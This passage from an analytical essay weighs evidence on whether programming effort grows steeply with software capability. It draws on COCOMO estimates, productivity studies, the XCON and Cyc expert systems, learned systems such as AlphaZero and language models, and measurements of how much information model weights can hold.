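| 1.12 | 2.2 | 13 | 174 | 2,291 |
| 1.20 | 2.3 | 16 | 251 | 3,981 |
| 2.00 (the square law that Dijkstra disputed) | 4 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Even with the highest of Boehm's exponents, making a program a thousand times longer only about quadruples the effort per line of code. At that exponent, productivity halves each time the program becomes 32 times longer.

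Boehm then multiplied the result by 15 further factors, such as the reliability that the customer requires. For the funds network, the product of these factors was 1.35, which raised the estimate to about 59 person-months. Going from the lowest-rated analysts and programmers to the highest-rated ones cuts the effort by a factor of about 4.2, so the same effort could produce a program more than three times as long. If the effort depends that heavily on who writes the program, this is what believers in an intelligence explosion would expect.

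The exponents are less certain than their two decimal places imply. Boehm's comparison of rival models lists values from 0.91 to 1.2. A later version of Boehm's model, described in InformIT's *Software Cost Estimation with COCOMO II*, relied on both data from 161 projects and expert judgment, so it partly reflects what experienced managers already believed. According to slides by PSM (1998), a software measurement group, this version replaced the three project types with five "scale factors", which let the exponent vary with the way an organisation works.

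COCOMO also needs the size of the program as an input. Boehm thought a cost estimate made at the earliest stage could easily be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, because nobody had yet settled what the program should do. There is no full specification for general intelligence, so nobody knows what size to put into the formula.

### Economies as well as diseconomies of scale

Other researchers have looked for Boehm's diseconomy of scale and often found the opposite. Banker, Chang and Kemerer (1994), in *Evidence on economies of scale in software development*, analysed 11 sets of project data and found both economies and diseconomies. Both could occur if, as Banker and Kemerer (1989) proposed in *Scale Economies in New Software Development*, productivity rises with project size up to a certain point and falls beyond it. This seems plausible, since even a very small project needs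 planning and setup, while a very large one needs a lot of coordination. Banker and Kemerer found that the most productive size varied widely between settings. In a study of maintenance work at one organisation, Banker, Slaughter and colleagues (1994) found that the most productive size was larger than 90% of the projects, so the organisation might have saved effort by combining small changes into bigger releases.

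Some of the disagreement comes from the statistics. In *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models*, Jørgensen and Kitchenham (2012) cite a survey of 12 studies whose exponents ranged from 0.66 to 1.49. Eight of the 12 were below 1, which implies economies of scale, although most software professionals seem to believe in diseconomies. Jørgensen and Kitchenham explain how the method of analysis could produce such a result.

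Researchers usually fit a straight line to the logarithms of effort and size, and its slope is the exponent. The standard method assumes that size has no random error and attributes all the scatter to effort. But people count code inconsistently, and errors in size make the fitted line flatter than the true one. Suppose the logarithms of effort and size have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. Fitting effort to size then gives an exponent of 0.8, an economy of scale. Fitting size to effort and then solving for effort gives 1/0.8, or 1.25, a diseconomy. Jørgensen and Kitchenham generated artificial data of this kind with a true exponent of exactly 1, so both answers were wrong. In general, the smaller exponent divided by the larger equals the square of the correlation, so the two agree only when the correlation is perfect.

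They then tried both directions on ten real data sets. The conclusions matched in only two, probably because those two had too few projects to show any departure from proportionality. In one data set, switching direction turned a statistically significant economy of scale into a significant diseconomy.

*Uncertainty in data causes inconsistent models to be fitted* (2016), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, reports the same reversal in another data set and gives a range of 0.6 to 1.5 for the exponents published over 40 years. It recommends a method that allows for errors in both quantities but requires an estimate of their size. The post uses 10%, a number "picked out of thin air to sound plausible". A tenfold increase in size takes about 4 times the effort with an exponent of 0.6 and about 32 times with an exponent of 1.5. This range is wide, but throughout it effort grows as a modest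 power of size.

A larger database is also inconclusive. In *An Empirical Study on the Factors Affecting Software Development Productivity*, Lavazza, Morasca and Tosi (2018) selected 989 new developments and 1,570 enhancements of existing programs from an international collection. They measured size in function points, which count features such as inputs, outputs and files, so a program's size doesn't depend on how many lines of code it has. They found no statistically significant formula relating effort to size for all the new developments together, or for all the enhancements. Within smaller groups, the exponents ranged from 0.54 to 1.20. New projects in Java showed an economy of scale (0.77) and enhancements in the older language PL/I showed a diseconomy (1.19), but for many groups they could not rule out an exponent of 1.

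Scale mattered little compared with everything else that differed between the projects. The most productive new development project delivered 660 times as many function points per hour as the least productive. The typical project in Access, a simple database tool, delivered about ten times as many as the typical project in the language C#, perhaps because people choose Access for easier jobs.

The same data make an exponential relation between effort and size very unlikely. The median new project had 322 function points and the largest had 7,400. If every additional 322 function points doubled the effort, the largest project would have taken about seven million times as many hours as the smallest. The most laborious project actually took about 420 times as many hours as the least laborious. Lavazza and colleagues excluded very large projects, but only four exceeded their limits.

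These records leave out many failures, though. Companies submit their projects voluntarily, and Lavazza and colleagues accept that well-organised companies may be more likely to submit them. A project abandoned because it became too tangled has no finished size to report. If effort rises steeply beyond some level of complexity, the projects that reached that level may be missing from the data.

Team size also complicates the evidence. *Economies and Diseconomies of Scale in Software Development* (Comstock, Jiang and Davies, 2011) found no consensus on whether large projects are more or less productive. According to Lavazza and colleagues, the paper's analysis of a large database showed that productivity rose strongly with project size and fell to a similar degree with team size. A blog post, *Software diseconomies of scale*, quotes research at ETH Zurich that also found lower productivity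 in larger open-source teams. Five people form 10 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and fifty people form 1,225. So part of the apparent difficulty of large programs comes from managing large groups of people, and a single programmer who could work ten times faster would avoid much of it.

### Glass's rule

Robert Glass, who wrote about software for practitioners, proposed a much steeper relation in *Sorting out Software Complexity* (Communications of the ACM). He wrote that every 25% increase in a problem's complexity increases the complexity of the software solution by 100%. He called this growth exponential and the finding "pretty ironclad".

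Glass had forgotten where the rule came from, and almost nobody he asked remembered, but someone eventually traced it to Woodfield's *An Experiment on Unit Increase in Problem Complexity* (1979). Woodfield had asked 18 graduate students to program two versions of the same small algorithm, one 25% more complex than the other. He measured eight characteristics of their programs and compared them with predictions from a mathematical model. Both the predictions and the measurements indicated that the more complex version doubled the complexity of the programming.

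The experiment covers only one increase in complexity, on one small algorithm. Many different curves fit two data points, so the results don't show what would happen if the problem became another 25% more complex. They also depend on how Woodfield defined a 25% increase in problem complexity.

Even if the rule held at every size, it would be a power law and not exponential growth, because it ties one percentage increase to another. To find the exponent k, solve

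1.25ᵏ = 2, so k = ln 2 / ln 1.25 ≈ 3.1.

A problem twice as complex then needs a solution about 8.6 times as complex, and a problem ten times as complex needs one about 1,300 times as complex. Growth would be exponential if the solution's complexity instead doubled each time the problem's complexity rose by a quarter of its original value. A problem ten times as complex would then require 36 doublings, making the solution about 69 billion times as complex.

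An exponent of 3.1 is still steep, and COCOMO's much lower exponents do not contradict it. COCOMO relates effort to the size of the solution, while Glass's rule relates the complexity of the solution to that of the problem. If both held, and a solution's complexity were the same as its length, the exponents would multiply. Effort would grow with the complexity of the problem to the power of about 3.7 (3.1 × 1.2), so a problem twice as complex would take about 13 times the effort. Someone who believes that programming gets disproportionately hard can therefore accept the COCOMO table and argue that the difficulty lies in how much code a harder problem needs. That argument's weakness is that its main evidence is one experiment with 18 students.

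Glass adds that explicit requirements turn into 50 times as many implicit ones during design. He heard this from a conference speaker who later couldn't supply a source, and he says he doesn't blame readers for being sceptical. Even if the figure is right, a constant factor of 50 would make every program harder to write without making the difficulty grow any faster.

### Possible interactions and actual ones

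There is also a theoretical argument that large programs should be much harder to write than the records suggest. A program with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts that might affect each other, so ten parts have 45 pairs and a thousand have 499,500. In *Agentic Software*, a paper from an investment firm, Cao (2026) counts the possible patterns of interaction. Each pair either interacts or doesn't, so there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) patterns, or about 35 trillion for ten parts. Cao contrasts this growth with people's ability to reason about interactions, which stays roughly constant.

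Haug and Marks similarly argue that every extra on-off sensor doubles the number of contingencies, or situations a system might face. In the Mind Matters interview *Iron Law of Complexity*, Haug applies this argument to a washing machine with sensors for the weight of the load and the dirtiness of the water. He then considers a program that classifies colour pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, and says that a full test would take 10^29,000 pictures. With 256 levels for each of three colours in every pixel, the number is actually far higher, about 10^72,000.

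Programs classify pictures even though no one has ever run such a test. Haug's own remedy is what he calls domain expertise. Someone who wants to tell wolves from dogs can ignore almost all of those possible pictures because they look like random static. Similarly, if each sensor in the washing machine simply adds some minutes to the wash, a program for 20 sensors needs only about 20 rules to cover all million or so combinations. The number of rules grows exponentially only if the right response to each sensor depends on the readings of all the others.

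Programmers try to limit the interactions within large programs by dividing them into modules. A module does one job and hides its inner workings, so the rest of the program depends only on a short description of what it does. If each of a thousand parts interacts with at most five others, there are at most 2,500 interactions, compared with 499,500 if every part interacted with every other. As long as that limit of five holds, doubling the number of parts only doubles the maximum number of interactions. Cao claims that modular design reduces complexity but not how fast it grows, which is true only if parts keep acquiring more connections as the program grows. Good design is supposed to prevent that.

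Sitaker (2015), in *Logarithmic maintainability and coupling*, infers from COCOMO that only a tiny fraction of the possible interactions between lines can exist in a large program. If every pair of lines could interact, effort should grow with the square of the program's length, but COCOMO's exponent for simple projects is about 1.05. A routine that tens of thousands of other places in the program rely on is almost impossible to change without breaking something. Programmers therefore depend on as little as they can, often writing a second version of something that already exists elsewhere, which keeps the exponent low but duplicates work.

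Frederick Brooks's distinction between accidental and essential complexity helps show where modules stop helping. Accidental complexity comes from the tools, such as a clumsy programming language, while essential complexity comes from the problem itself. A tax program has to handle every exception in the tax code, and if one exception changes how another applies, no arrangement of modules can remove the connection. Essential complexity also limits what better tools can achieve. If half the work on a project is due to accidental complexity, a perfect tool only doubles productivity. A tenfold gain is possible only if accidental complexity accounts for at least nine-tenths of the work.

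Records of payroll and banking software cannot settle whether intelligence is mostly like the washing machine with independent sensors or mostly like the tax code. Companies tend to commission programs they expect their programmers to be able to divide up. If a mind needs most of its parts to interact with most of the others, the low exponents in this section come from the wrong kind of program. In his doctoral dissertation, *Enhanced Effort Estimation by Extending Basic Programming Models to Include Modularity Factors*, Woodfield tried to estimate how much complexity the connections between modules add, which is closer to the quantity that matters than program length is.

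### Reuse and programmers' productivity

Some programmers think that difficulty should grow more slowly than capability, because new code can use everything that already exists. Sitaker's strong form of the argument is that if each new line can draw on all of a program's existing abilities, it should add functionality in proportion to what is already there. Functionality would then grow exponentially with the amount of code. Even if effort grew with the square of the amount of code, functionality would still outgrow it, and the hypothesis of rising difficulty would be backwards.

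Sitaker points out that functionality doesn't grow exponentially with program size in practice. A few hundred or a few thousand lines are enough for a search engine, a compiler or the core of an operating system. If functionality grew exponentially, a program of a hundred thousand lines would look like alien technology, yet programs with millions of lines are common and often barely work. He attributes this to the sparse connections that keep large programs manageable, since code that avoids depending on other code can't benefit much from it. When he imagined a densely connected program that took full advantage of reuse, his rough numbers suggested that the benefits would not outweigh the extra effort for decades. He admits that he more or less made the numbers up, and that functionality has no obvious unit.

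A weaker version of the argument does hold. A programmer today can add speech recognition to an application with a few lines that call someone else's code. A few lines are enough only because other people have already done years of work, but nobody has to do that work again. An estimate of the effort needed for the next improvement should therefore not include all the effort that went into what it builds on.

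Writing on Edge, Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software development doubles about every six years. He based this on his own experience, saying that teams of three or four people could now achieve in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people a year or more. If "a few months" means three or four, that is roughly a twelvefold gain, or a doubling every seven years, which is reasonably close to his estimate. But he had a thesis to defend and was comparing different projects from memory.

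In the project database, however, Lavazza and colleagues found signs that productivity, in function points per hour, was lower after 1996 than before. This doesn't refute Kurzweil, because function points don't count improvements in security, reliability and other qualities that customers may have come to expect. Still, one developer's recollection is not enough evidence to rely on a six-year doubling.

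If Kurzweil's estimate is right, its effect depends on how fast the required effort grows. If effort grows as program length to the power of 1.2, a team of constant size could double the length of the programs it writes about every seven years. If each new level of capability took ten times the effort of the last, the same team would gain one level about every 20 years.

### What AI-written code changes

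AI systems have greatly reduced the effort of producing code. In 2026, an AI-assisted port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, covered 535,496 lines in 11 days. For a new program of that length, Boehm's formula gives between about 200 and 440 person-years, depending on the type of project. The comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because a port re-creates an existing program. The old version determines almost everything the new one should do, and anyone can check the new one by comparing the behaviour of the two. The port is good evidence that translating a large program no longer takes years, but it shows much less about the effort of designing one.

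Coding was a small part of the work even in the 1950s. Boehm cites a 1956 analysis of programs with about 100,000 instructions, in which specifications took 40% of the effort, coding 10% and testing 50%. At those proportions, a machine that wrote all the code instantly and for free would raise productivity by about 11%. A machine that also did all the testing would multiply it by 2.5. Modern projects divide their time differently, but the calculation explains why a huge increase in code can come with only a small increase in finished software.

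Studies of AI's effect on programmers show this kind of gap. He et al. measured 2.09 times as many pull requests (code changes submitted for review) with AI as without it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases by only 30%.

The last pair of figures does not reliably show how effort grows with output. If coding activity measured effort, 2.8 times the activity for 1.3 times the releases would mean that effort grows as output to the power of about 3.9, which is even steeper than Glass's rule. But AI has greatly reduced the effort behind each unit of activity, and the calculation compares the top of one range with a single figure for the other. A more likely explanation for the gap is that people still decide what to build, review the changes and choose when to publish, and these steps have not sped up as much.

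Lines of code and releases are not good measures of capability. Porting a program can add half a million lines without letting users do anything new, and a programmer may improve a program by replacing a thousand lines with a hundred better ones. A release may contain anything from one corrected spelling to a year's work. It would be better to test programs on a fixed set of tasks and record all the human and machine work it took to build the ones that could do them.

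Cao argues that AI removes the old limit on complexity, because a model's ability to reason about a program grows with its training while a human's doesn't. The same paper cites a benchmark that counts against this, at least for now. EvoClaw tested 12 AI models on long sequences of changes to the same program, where early mistakes remain in the code and affect later work. The models scored above 80% on isolated tasks and at most 38% on the continuous ones. Accumulated errors could easily cause a drop of that size, since a programmer who gets each change right 80% of the time has only a 41% chance of getting four in a row right. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests that AI has so far made code much easier to write and only somewhat easier to maintain. Maintenance was also a serious burden for the hand-written expert systems of earlier AI.

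Studies of AI-written code don't show whether AI changes the exponent or only the price of each hour of work. If AI only makes work ten times cheaper, the same budget pays for a program about seven times as long when the exponent is 1.2. But if each level of capability costs ten times as much as the last, the same saving pays for only one more level.

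## Hand-written and learned AI systems compared

Payroll and banking programs are weak evidence about minds, so this section looks at programs that people wrote to be intelligent. Two famous ones, XCON and Cyc, consisted mainly of hand-written rules, and adding abilities usually meant adding rules. Most recent progress has come from learned systems, whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers (weights) fitted to data. Their written code has sometimes become much shorter as they improved. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that more intelligence always takes more programming. But some of the effort has moved to work that a count of lines of code doesn't measure.

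### XCON

In the late 1970s, customers of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) could choose from about 400 components for one model of computer, so almost every order was different. Someone had to check that each order was complete and work out where every part went in the cabinets. DEC tried several times to automate the job with ordinary programs and failed. John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, then wrote an expert system, which imitates a specialist by applying if-then rules. He called it R1, and DEC called it XCON.

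*The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) gives the number of rules up to 1980. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984), an account by a DEC employee, gives the next two figures, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the last.

| Date | Rules | State of the system |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | A prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Complex orders for one model, the VAX-11/780 |
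| Mid-1980 | 500 | The same job and a little more, after a rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | A second model, floor plans and customers' special requirements |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | DEC's own staff take over maintenance |
| 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 computers made in the United States, and some other machines |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change every year |

The prototype had only a third of the knowledge it needed, though McDermott had guessed it had half. Special situations took twice as many rules as the basic task. But the rules did not get slower to write. The first 250 took about three person-months, and McDermott, apparently working mostly alone, added the next 500 in five months.

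XCON also became more accurate. DEC's experts found 12 mistakes in 50 test orders in late 1979. Over the following year, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, and roughly three-fifths of the reports identified real faults in the rules or the component data, which again comes to about 24% of orders. By 1986, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University teaching page, XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year. If these error rates count the same things, XCON went from about 4 orders per error to between 20 and 50, which is 5 to 12 times better. Over the same period, the number of rules grew by a factor of between 3 and 12, and XCON came to cover many more machines. These figures show no sign that the effort required grew exponentially. The curve would look much steeper if accuracy were measured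 in percentage points, because a gain of about 20 points took several times as many rules.

The case looks worse when maintenance is included. Changing half of 6,200 rules each year means 3,100 changes, or about 60 a week. Many of these must have been for new DEC products rather than to fix mistakes, since Polit describes the staff as continually updating XCON for new options. He thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. If half the rules have to change every year whatever the size of the system, a team that can write or revise 3,100 rules a year can keep 6,200 up to date but has no time to add any, and doubling the rules would require doubling the team. This growth is only linear, but the work recurs every year, and it looks a lot like Lanier's future in which almost everybody works on maintenance.

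Programming effort would grow faster than linearly if each change also became harder, and Soloway and colleagues report that XCON was increasingly difficult to change. In 1980, McDermott had added whole new functions with almost no change to the existing rules. The rules had presumably started to interfere with each other since then, although nobody can estimate the exponent without records of hours per change. DEC wrote a successor in a new language designed for easier maintenance, so its engineers evidently thought that at least part of the difficulty was accidental, in Brooks's sense.

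The 1980 rewrite suggests the same. Four people spent about four person-months in total on it, and they cut the number of rules by a third while adding some abilities. They eliminated about 150 rules by removing redundancy, generalising and simplifying. McDermott thought that a program like this has to grow piecemeal, because experts remember what they know only when they see the program make a mistake, and that this kind of growth leaves the program disorganised. The number of rules therefore partly reflects how long it had been since the program was last reorganised.

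At first, staffing grew much faster than the number of rules. McDermott needed less than a person-year to make R1 good enough to start using. DEC then set up a group of 12 to look after it: a manager, five people to maintain and extend the program, three to collect data on components and three to fit it into the company's procedures. The group needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could take over. DEC later gave its trainees a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

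McDermott almost began with a different line of computers, the PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many components as the VAX and vaguer rules about how they fitted together. He believed that if he had, DEC would never have adopted R1. He called the VAX "a perfect size". As with ordinary software projects, the record is skewed towards tasks that people could divide into loosely connected pieces. XCON also only ever configured computers, so it can't show how the number of rules grows as a system becomes more general.

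### Cyc

Cyc was meant to be general. Doug Lenat, an AI researcher, started it in the mid-1980s to give computers the common sense that books leave out. For example, you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table (Lenat, 1995). Cyc's staff found such facts by reading ordinary sentences and asking what the writer had assumed. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", a reader knows whose head is wet because horses have heads and barns don't. They then generalised this as far as possible (animals have heads), wrote it in formal logic and checked it against what Cyc already contained.

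*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) puts the total effort on Cyc at 2,000 person-years over four decades, for tens of millions of hand-written assertions. Liu's *Cyc*, a critical obituary of the project, gives 30 million rules and a cost of $200 million. At 2,000 working hours a year, 2,000 person-years for 30 million rules is about eight minutes per rule.

Each assertion seems to have taken less work to add as Cyc grew. Lenat spoke of about a million assertions in 1995. If Cyc employed about 50 people throughout, as the total suggests, they added roughly 2,000 assertions per person-year up to then and nearly 20,000 per person-year afterwards. This tenfold gain is very rough, because Lenat's million was a loose figure and later assertions may have been less valuable. But it fits with the tools that Cycorp, Lenat's company, built on top of Cyc to help its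 staff. One suggested how far to generalise a new assertion, and another pointed out contradictions with existing ones.

Generalising also saved work. Cyc's staff would have needed around a hundred million separate rules to state that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. They instead loaded the biological classification and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other. Lenat and Marcus estimate that without such shortcuts the project would have taken a trillion person-hours instead of a few million. Dijkstra's point about abstraction therefore also applies to a program meant to be intelligent.

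Speed was harder to get from general methods. Cyc had a general theorem prover that could in principle draw any conclusion that followed from its rules. Lenat eventually noticed that the prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so his team switched it off. Cyc relied instead on specialised reasoners, such as one for quadratic equations and one for balancing chemical equations. It had 20 of them in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. When a new application ran too slowly, the staff asked human experts how they avoided the long chain of reasoning, and often wrote another reasoner. This fits Hutter's point that longer programs can save running time, but it also means that each new field could require more programming. Hiring more people didn't help, because in Cycorp's experiments larger teams usually got less done in total.

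Cyc's maker said it could build arguments a hundred steps long in seconds and show the source of every step. When asked whether a person watching their daughter take her first step is smiling, it could use rules about love, accomplishment and happiness to infer that they probably are. It could also work out how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that, after 31 years, Cyc's developers considered it ready for commercial use.

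Outsiders were less impressed. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence and says the company's secrecy made matters worse. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to Cyc's aims, describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm. In *Logic, Math and AI*, Stephen Wolfram, who created the Mathematica software, calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment" but says he never managed to use it.

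Cyc does not directly confirm that difficulty rises, because Cycorp published no series of scores on a fixed test to compare with the person-years of work. A disappointing result after 2,000 person-years could mean that each step towards common sense takes more work than the last. It could equally mean that formal logic was a poor way to represent common sense, in which case the steps would have been disappointing however much work went into them. I think the second explanation is more likely, because learned systems have since acquired a great deal of common sense without anyone entering basic facts by hand, such as that horses have heads.

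### How fitting replaces programming

In the simple version of Haug's washing machine, each of 20 sensors adds some minutes to the wash. A programmer can find out the 20 numbers and write 20 rules, or write a short program that fits the numbers to records of washes that a skilled operator has timed. The program starts with all 20 numbers at zero. For each record, it adds up the numbers for the active sensors and compares the total with the operator's time. If the total is too low, it raises those numbers slightly, and if it is too high, it lowers them. After enough records, the numbers settle near the right values.

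With 2,000 sensors, the hand-written method needs 2,000 rules, while the learned method needs the same short program as before, with more records and more computing. A neural network works the same way, but its weights combine in many layers, so it can also represent cases where one sensor's effect depends on the others. A language model's training program repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, measures the error, calculates how a small change in each weight would have reduced that error, and adjusts all the weights.

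Kurzweil recommended self-organising methods to Lanier, though he added in his reply on Edge that they are not "an easy short cut" to intelligent behaviour. His own field, speech recognition, gave him some evidence. In 1985, a speech recognition program cost $5,000, had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and needed three hours of training by its user. By 2001, one that cost $50 had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and needed five minutes. Prices don't measure programming effort, and faster computers account for part of the improvement. Kurzweil also expected engineers to get their methods by modelling the brain region by region, but the systems that eventually proved him right about learning copied far less from the brain.

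### Programs that shrank as they improved

Google Translate is the most quoted example. In 2016, Google began replacing its older system with a neural network and reported about 60% fewer translation errors on average in a test on simple sentences. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, later said that the change had reduced 500,000 lines of code to 500. The old system already learned phrases from translated documents, so it wasn't hand-written in the way Cyc was. Google removed the components that engineers had separately designed to align words, choose phrases and put them in order. The 500 lines also depend on TensorFlow, a far larger general library that Google had written for neural networks. Other projects use it too, so only a small share of the work on it can be attributed to Translate.

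The game-playing programs from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, are a cleaner test because a game's rules don't change and its result is easy to score. Each new program used less human knowledge than the one before.

| Program | Knowledge that DeepMind removed | Knowledge that remained |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | (starting point) | Games by human experts, some hand-designed features of the board, the rules of Go |
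| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | The experts' games and the hand-designed features | The rules, the shape of the board and its symmetries |
| AlphaZero (2017) | The symmetries, which chess and shogi (Japanese chess) lack | The rules of each game, the shape of the board, the usual number of legal moves, a maximum length for chess and shogi games |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules, when planning ahead | Which moves are legal in the current position, who won, the shape of the board |

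AlphaGo learned first from experts' moves and then by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, starting from random play. It was also simpler, using one network where AlphaGo had used two (DeepMind, 2017). *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a world champion. The human games were apparently unnecessary, and may even have held AlphaGo back.

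Earlier chess programs contained decades of specialised work, and adapting them to another problem took "significant human effort", according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero used one algorithm for three games and beat the leading program in each. MuZero matched it at all three while learning to predict the results of its moves, and the same method set records on a collection of 57 Atari video games. The developers of Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero had beaten, also adopted a small neural network to judge positions in 2020, and by 2024 they had deleted the hand-written rules for that job. They kept Stockfish's search for good moves, which people had designed and tuned over many years.

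These cases also show what it takes to add a function. When DEC wanted R1 to handle a second model of computer, two people had to write new rules. To add shogi to AlphaZero, its programmers supplied the rules of the game and a way to represent the board, then ran the training again. They did not have to know how to play shogi well. They could reuse their earlier work, but they had to train the network from scratch because abilities didn't carry over between games. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

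Language models can be short programs too. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released nanochat, which covers every stage from processing raw text to a chat window in about 8,000 lines. At about 40 characters per line, that is roughly 320 kilobytes, less than a photograph from a phone. In February 2026, he published microgpt, which trains and runs a tiny language model in about 200 lines of Python without any outside libraries. The model only learns to invent plausible names, but its algorithm is essentially the one that large models use. Most of the extra code in a bigger system makes the same calculation run fast on many chips.

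### Where the complexity went

The weights are far larger than the code. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information weights can hold. They trained small models on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. As the data grew, the amount each model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is essentially one weight). At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes, which is about 1.4 million times the size of nanochat's code.

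The figure of 450 gigabytes is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in that experiment had about 20 million parameters, and a trillion is 50,000 times as many. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which would mean 250 to 500 gigabytes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a different kind of small model, which would mean about 100 gigabytes.

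Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that models may hold substantially more knowledge than earlier experiments suggest. They trained small networks on up to 49,920 random facts and found that the width a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But each network also had a table with a row of weights for every name and relation. This table grew with the number of facts, so the total number of parameters grew at least in proportion to the facts, which is consistent with a fixed number of bits per parameter. In any case, a trillion weights stored at 16 bits each can't hold more than 2,000 gigabytes, and any of these figures is far larger than the size of the code.

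Cyc can be used to estimate the work of writing that much by hand. If one of its assertions takes up 100 bytes, 450 gigabytes is 4.5 billion assertions. At eight minutes each, they would take 300,000 person-years to write. This comparison overstates the model's useful knowledge, since much of what it stores is probably trivia and a good general rule can be worth a million specific facts. Still, nobody could have paid for a project that large, and fitting the model to data made it unnecessary.

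For a language model, most of this information comes from text that people wrote, but the model can't copy it all. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text took up about 7,000 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of that text. In their experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until they were full and only then began to do better on text they hadn't seen. One explanation the researchers offer is that a full model can make room only by finding patterns that many passages share. Those patterns serve the same purpose as the general rules Cyc's staff wrote, such as the rule about animals they derived from an example about a wet horse.

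AlphaZero had no human games to learn from, so its information has a different origin. Anyone with the code, the rules and the same starting random numbers could in principle regenerate its weights exactly. The weights therefore have tiny algorithmic complexity, however many megabytes they fill, and AlphaZero gained what it has beyond its source code by computing. So learning can move the complexity of a hand-written system into either the training data or the training time. The data or training time needed may grow faster than the programming effort did.

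### The work that line counts leave out

The programming effort behind a learned system also includes data pipelines, tests and the software that keeps thousands of chips working together, so the system's shortest file is a poor measure of that effort. McDermott made a similar point about R1, saying that the smaller part of the effort had to do with AI and the larger part went into explaining the program to the growing number of people who had to work with it.

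*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, gives the best-known estimate for learned systems. It suggests that a mature system might end up with at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code, which connects the machine-learning code to everything else. At that ratio, Translate's 500 lines would have come with at least 9,500 lines of glue code. The total would still be about a fiftieth the size of the old system, so glue code doesn't reverse the comparison unless the true ratio is far worse.

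Some of the work of building a learned system doesn't appear in its code. Basareh and colleagues tuned the training settings, such as how fast the weights change, with at least 360 training runs for each of their studies. They attribute the poorer results of earlier experiments to insufficient tuning and training. They also cite work in which models stored 1 bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times and 2 bits after seeing it 1,000 times. Two teams can run nearly identical programs and get very different systems because one may have spent months on trial and error.

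The number of people who work on a language model has grown. OpenAI's 2019 paper on its language model GPT-2 had six authors. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models credited more than 500 people, although the design of the network had changed fairly little. Customs about who gets credit explain some of the increase, and Llama 3 was also a much larger project. Even so, the two lists suggest that building language models still takes human effort.

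Training environments may be the part of the programming work that grows fastest. An environment is a setting where a system tries things and gets a score, and for chess it needs little more than the rules. AlphaZero's programmers had to specify the input, the legal moves and the end of the game, and the score was who won. A system learning to repair large programs needs real programs to work on, with tests that distinguish good repairs from bad ones. In a field like medical research, a single trial could take years, and experts might disagree about whether it had succeeded. If harder skills need environments that are harder to build, programming effort could rise again with capability, with the added work going into the environments rather than the system itself.

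Faults are also harder to fix in learned systems. When XCON put a part in the wrong place, an engineer could find the rule responsible and change it, and Cyc could list every assertion behind an answer. A fault in a language model can't be traced to a line of code, so its developers usually have to experiment. They collect examples of better behaviour, train the model further, and then test it again on everything else in case the correction has damaged something. Learned systems do avoid the tangle of half-compatible rules that made XCON hard to change.

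How steeply this work grows depends mostly on how much of it each new skill can share. A language model's developers build one pipeline, and the model learns French, some law and some chemistry in the same training run. The effort per skill may therefore be very small even if the total is large. But if further progress requires a separate training environment and set of tests for every profession, the developers will be in a position closer to that of DEC, which needed more staff as XCON's list of machines got longer.

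## How much computing and data each gain in capability costs

Learning from data saves programmers a lot of work, but it takes computing, and the amount needed could rise as steeply as programming effort was supposed to. How steeply it rises depends on how capability is measured. Even small gains in the accuracy of text prediction take many times more computing, while doubling the length of the tasks a system can complete seems to take only about two to six times as much. Both comparisons apply at a single point in time, and better methods reduce the computing needed for any given level of performance every year.

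### Scaling laws

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss measures how badly it predicts. At a loss of L, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next is e⁻ᴸ, which is about 1 in 400 at a loss of 6 and about 1 in 20 at a loss of 3.

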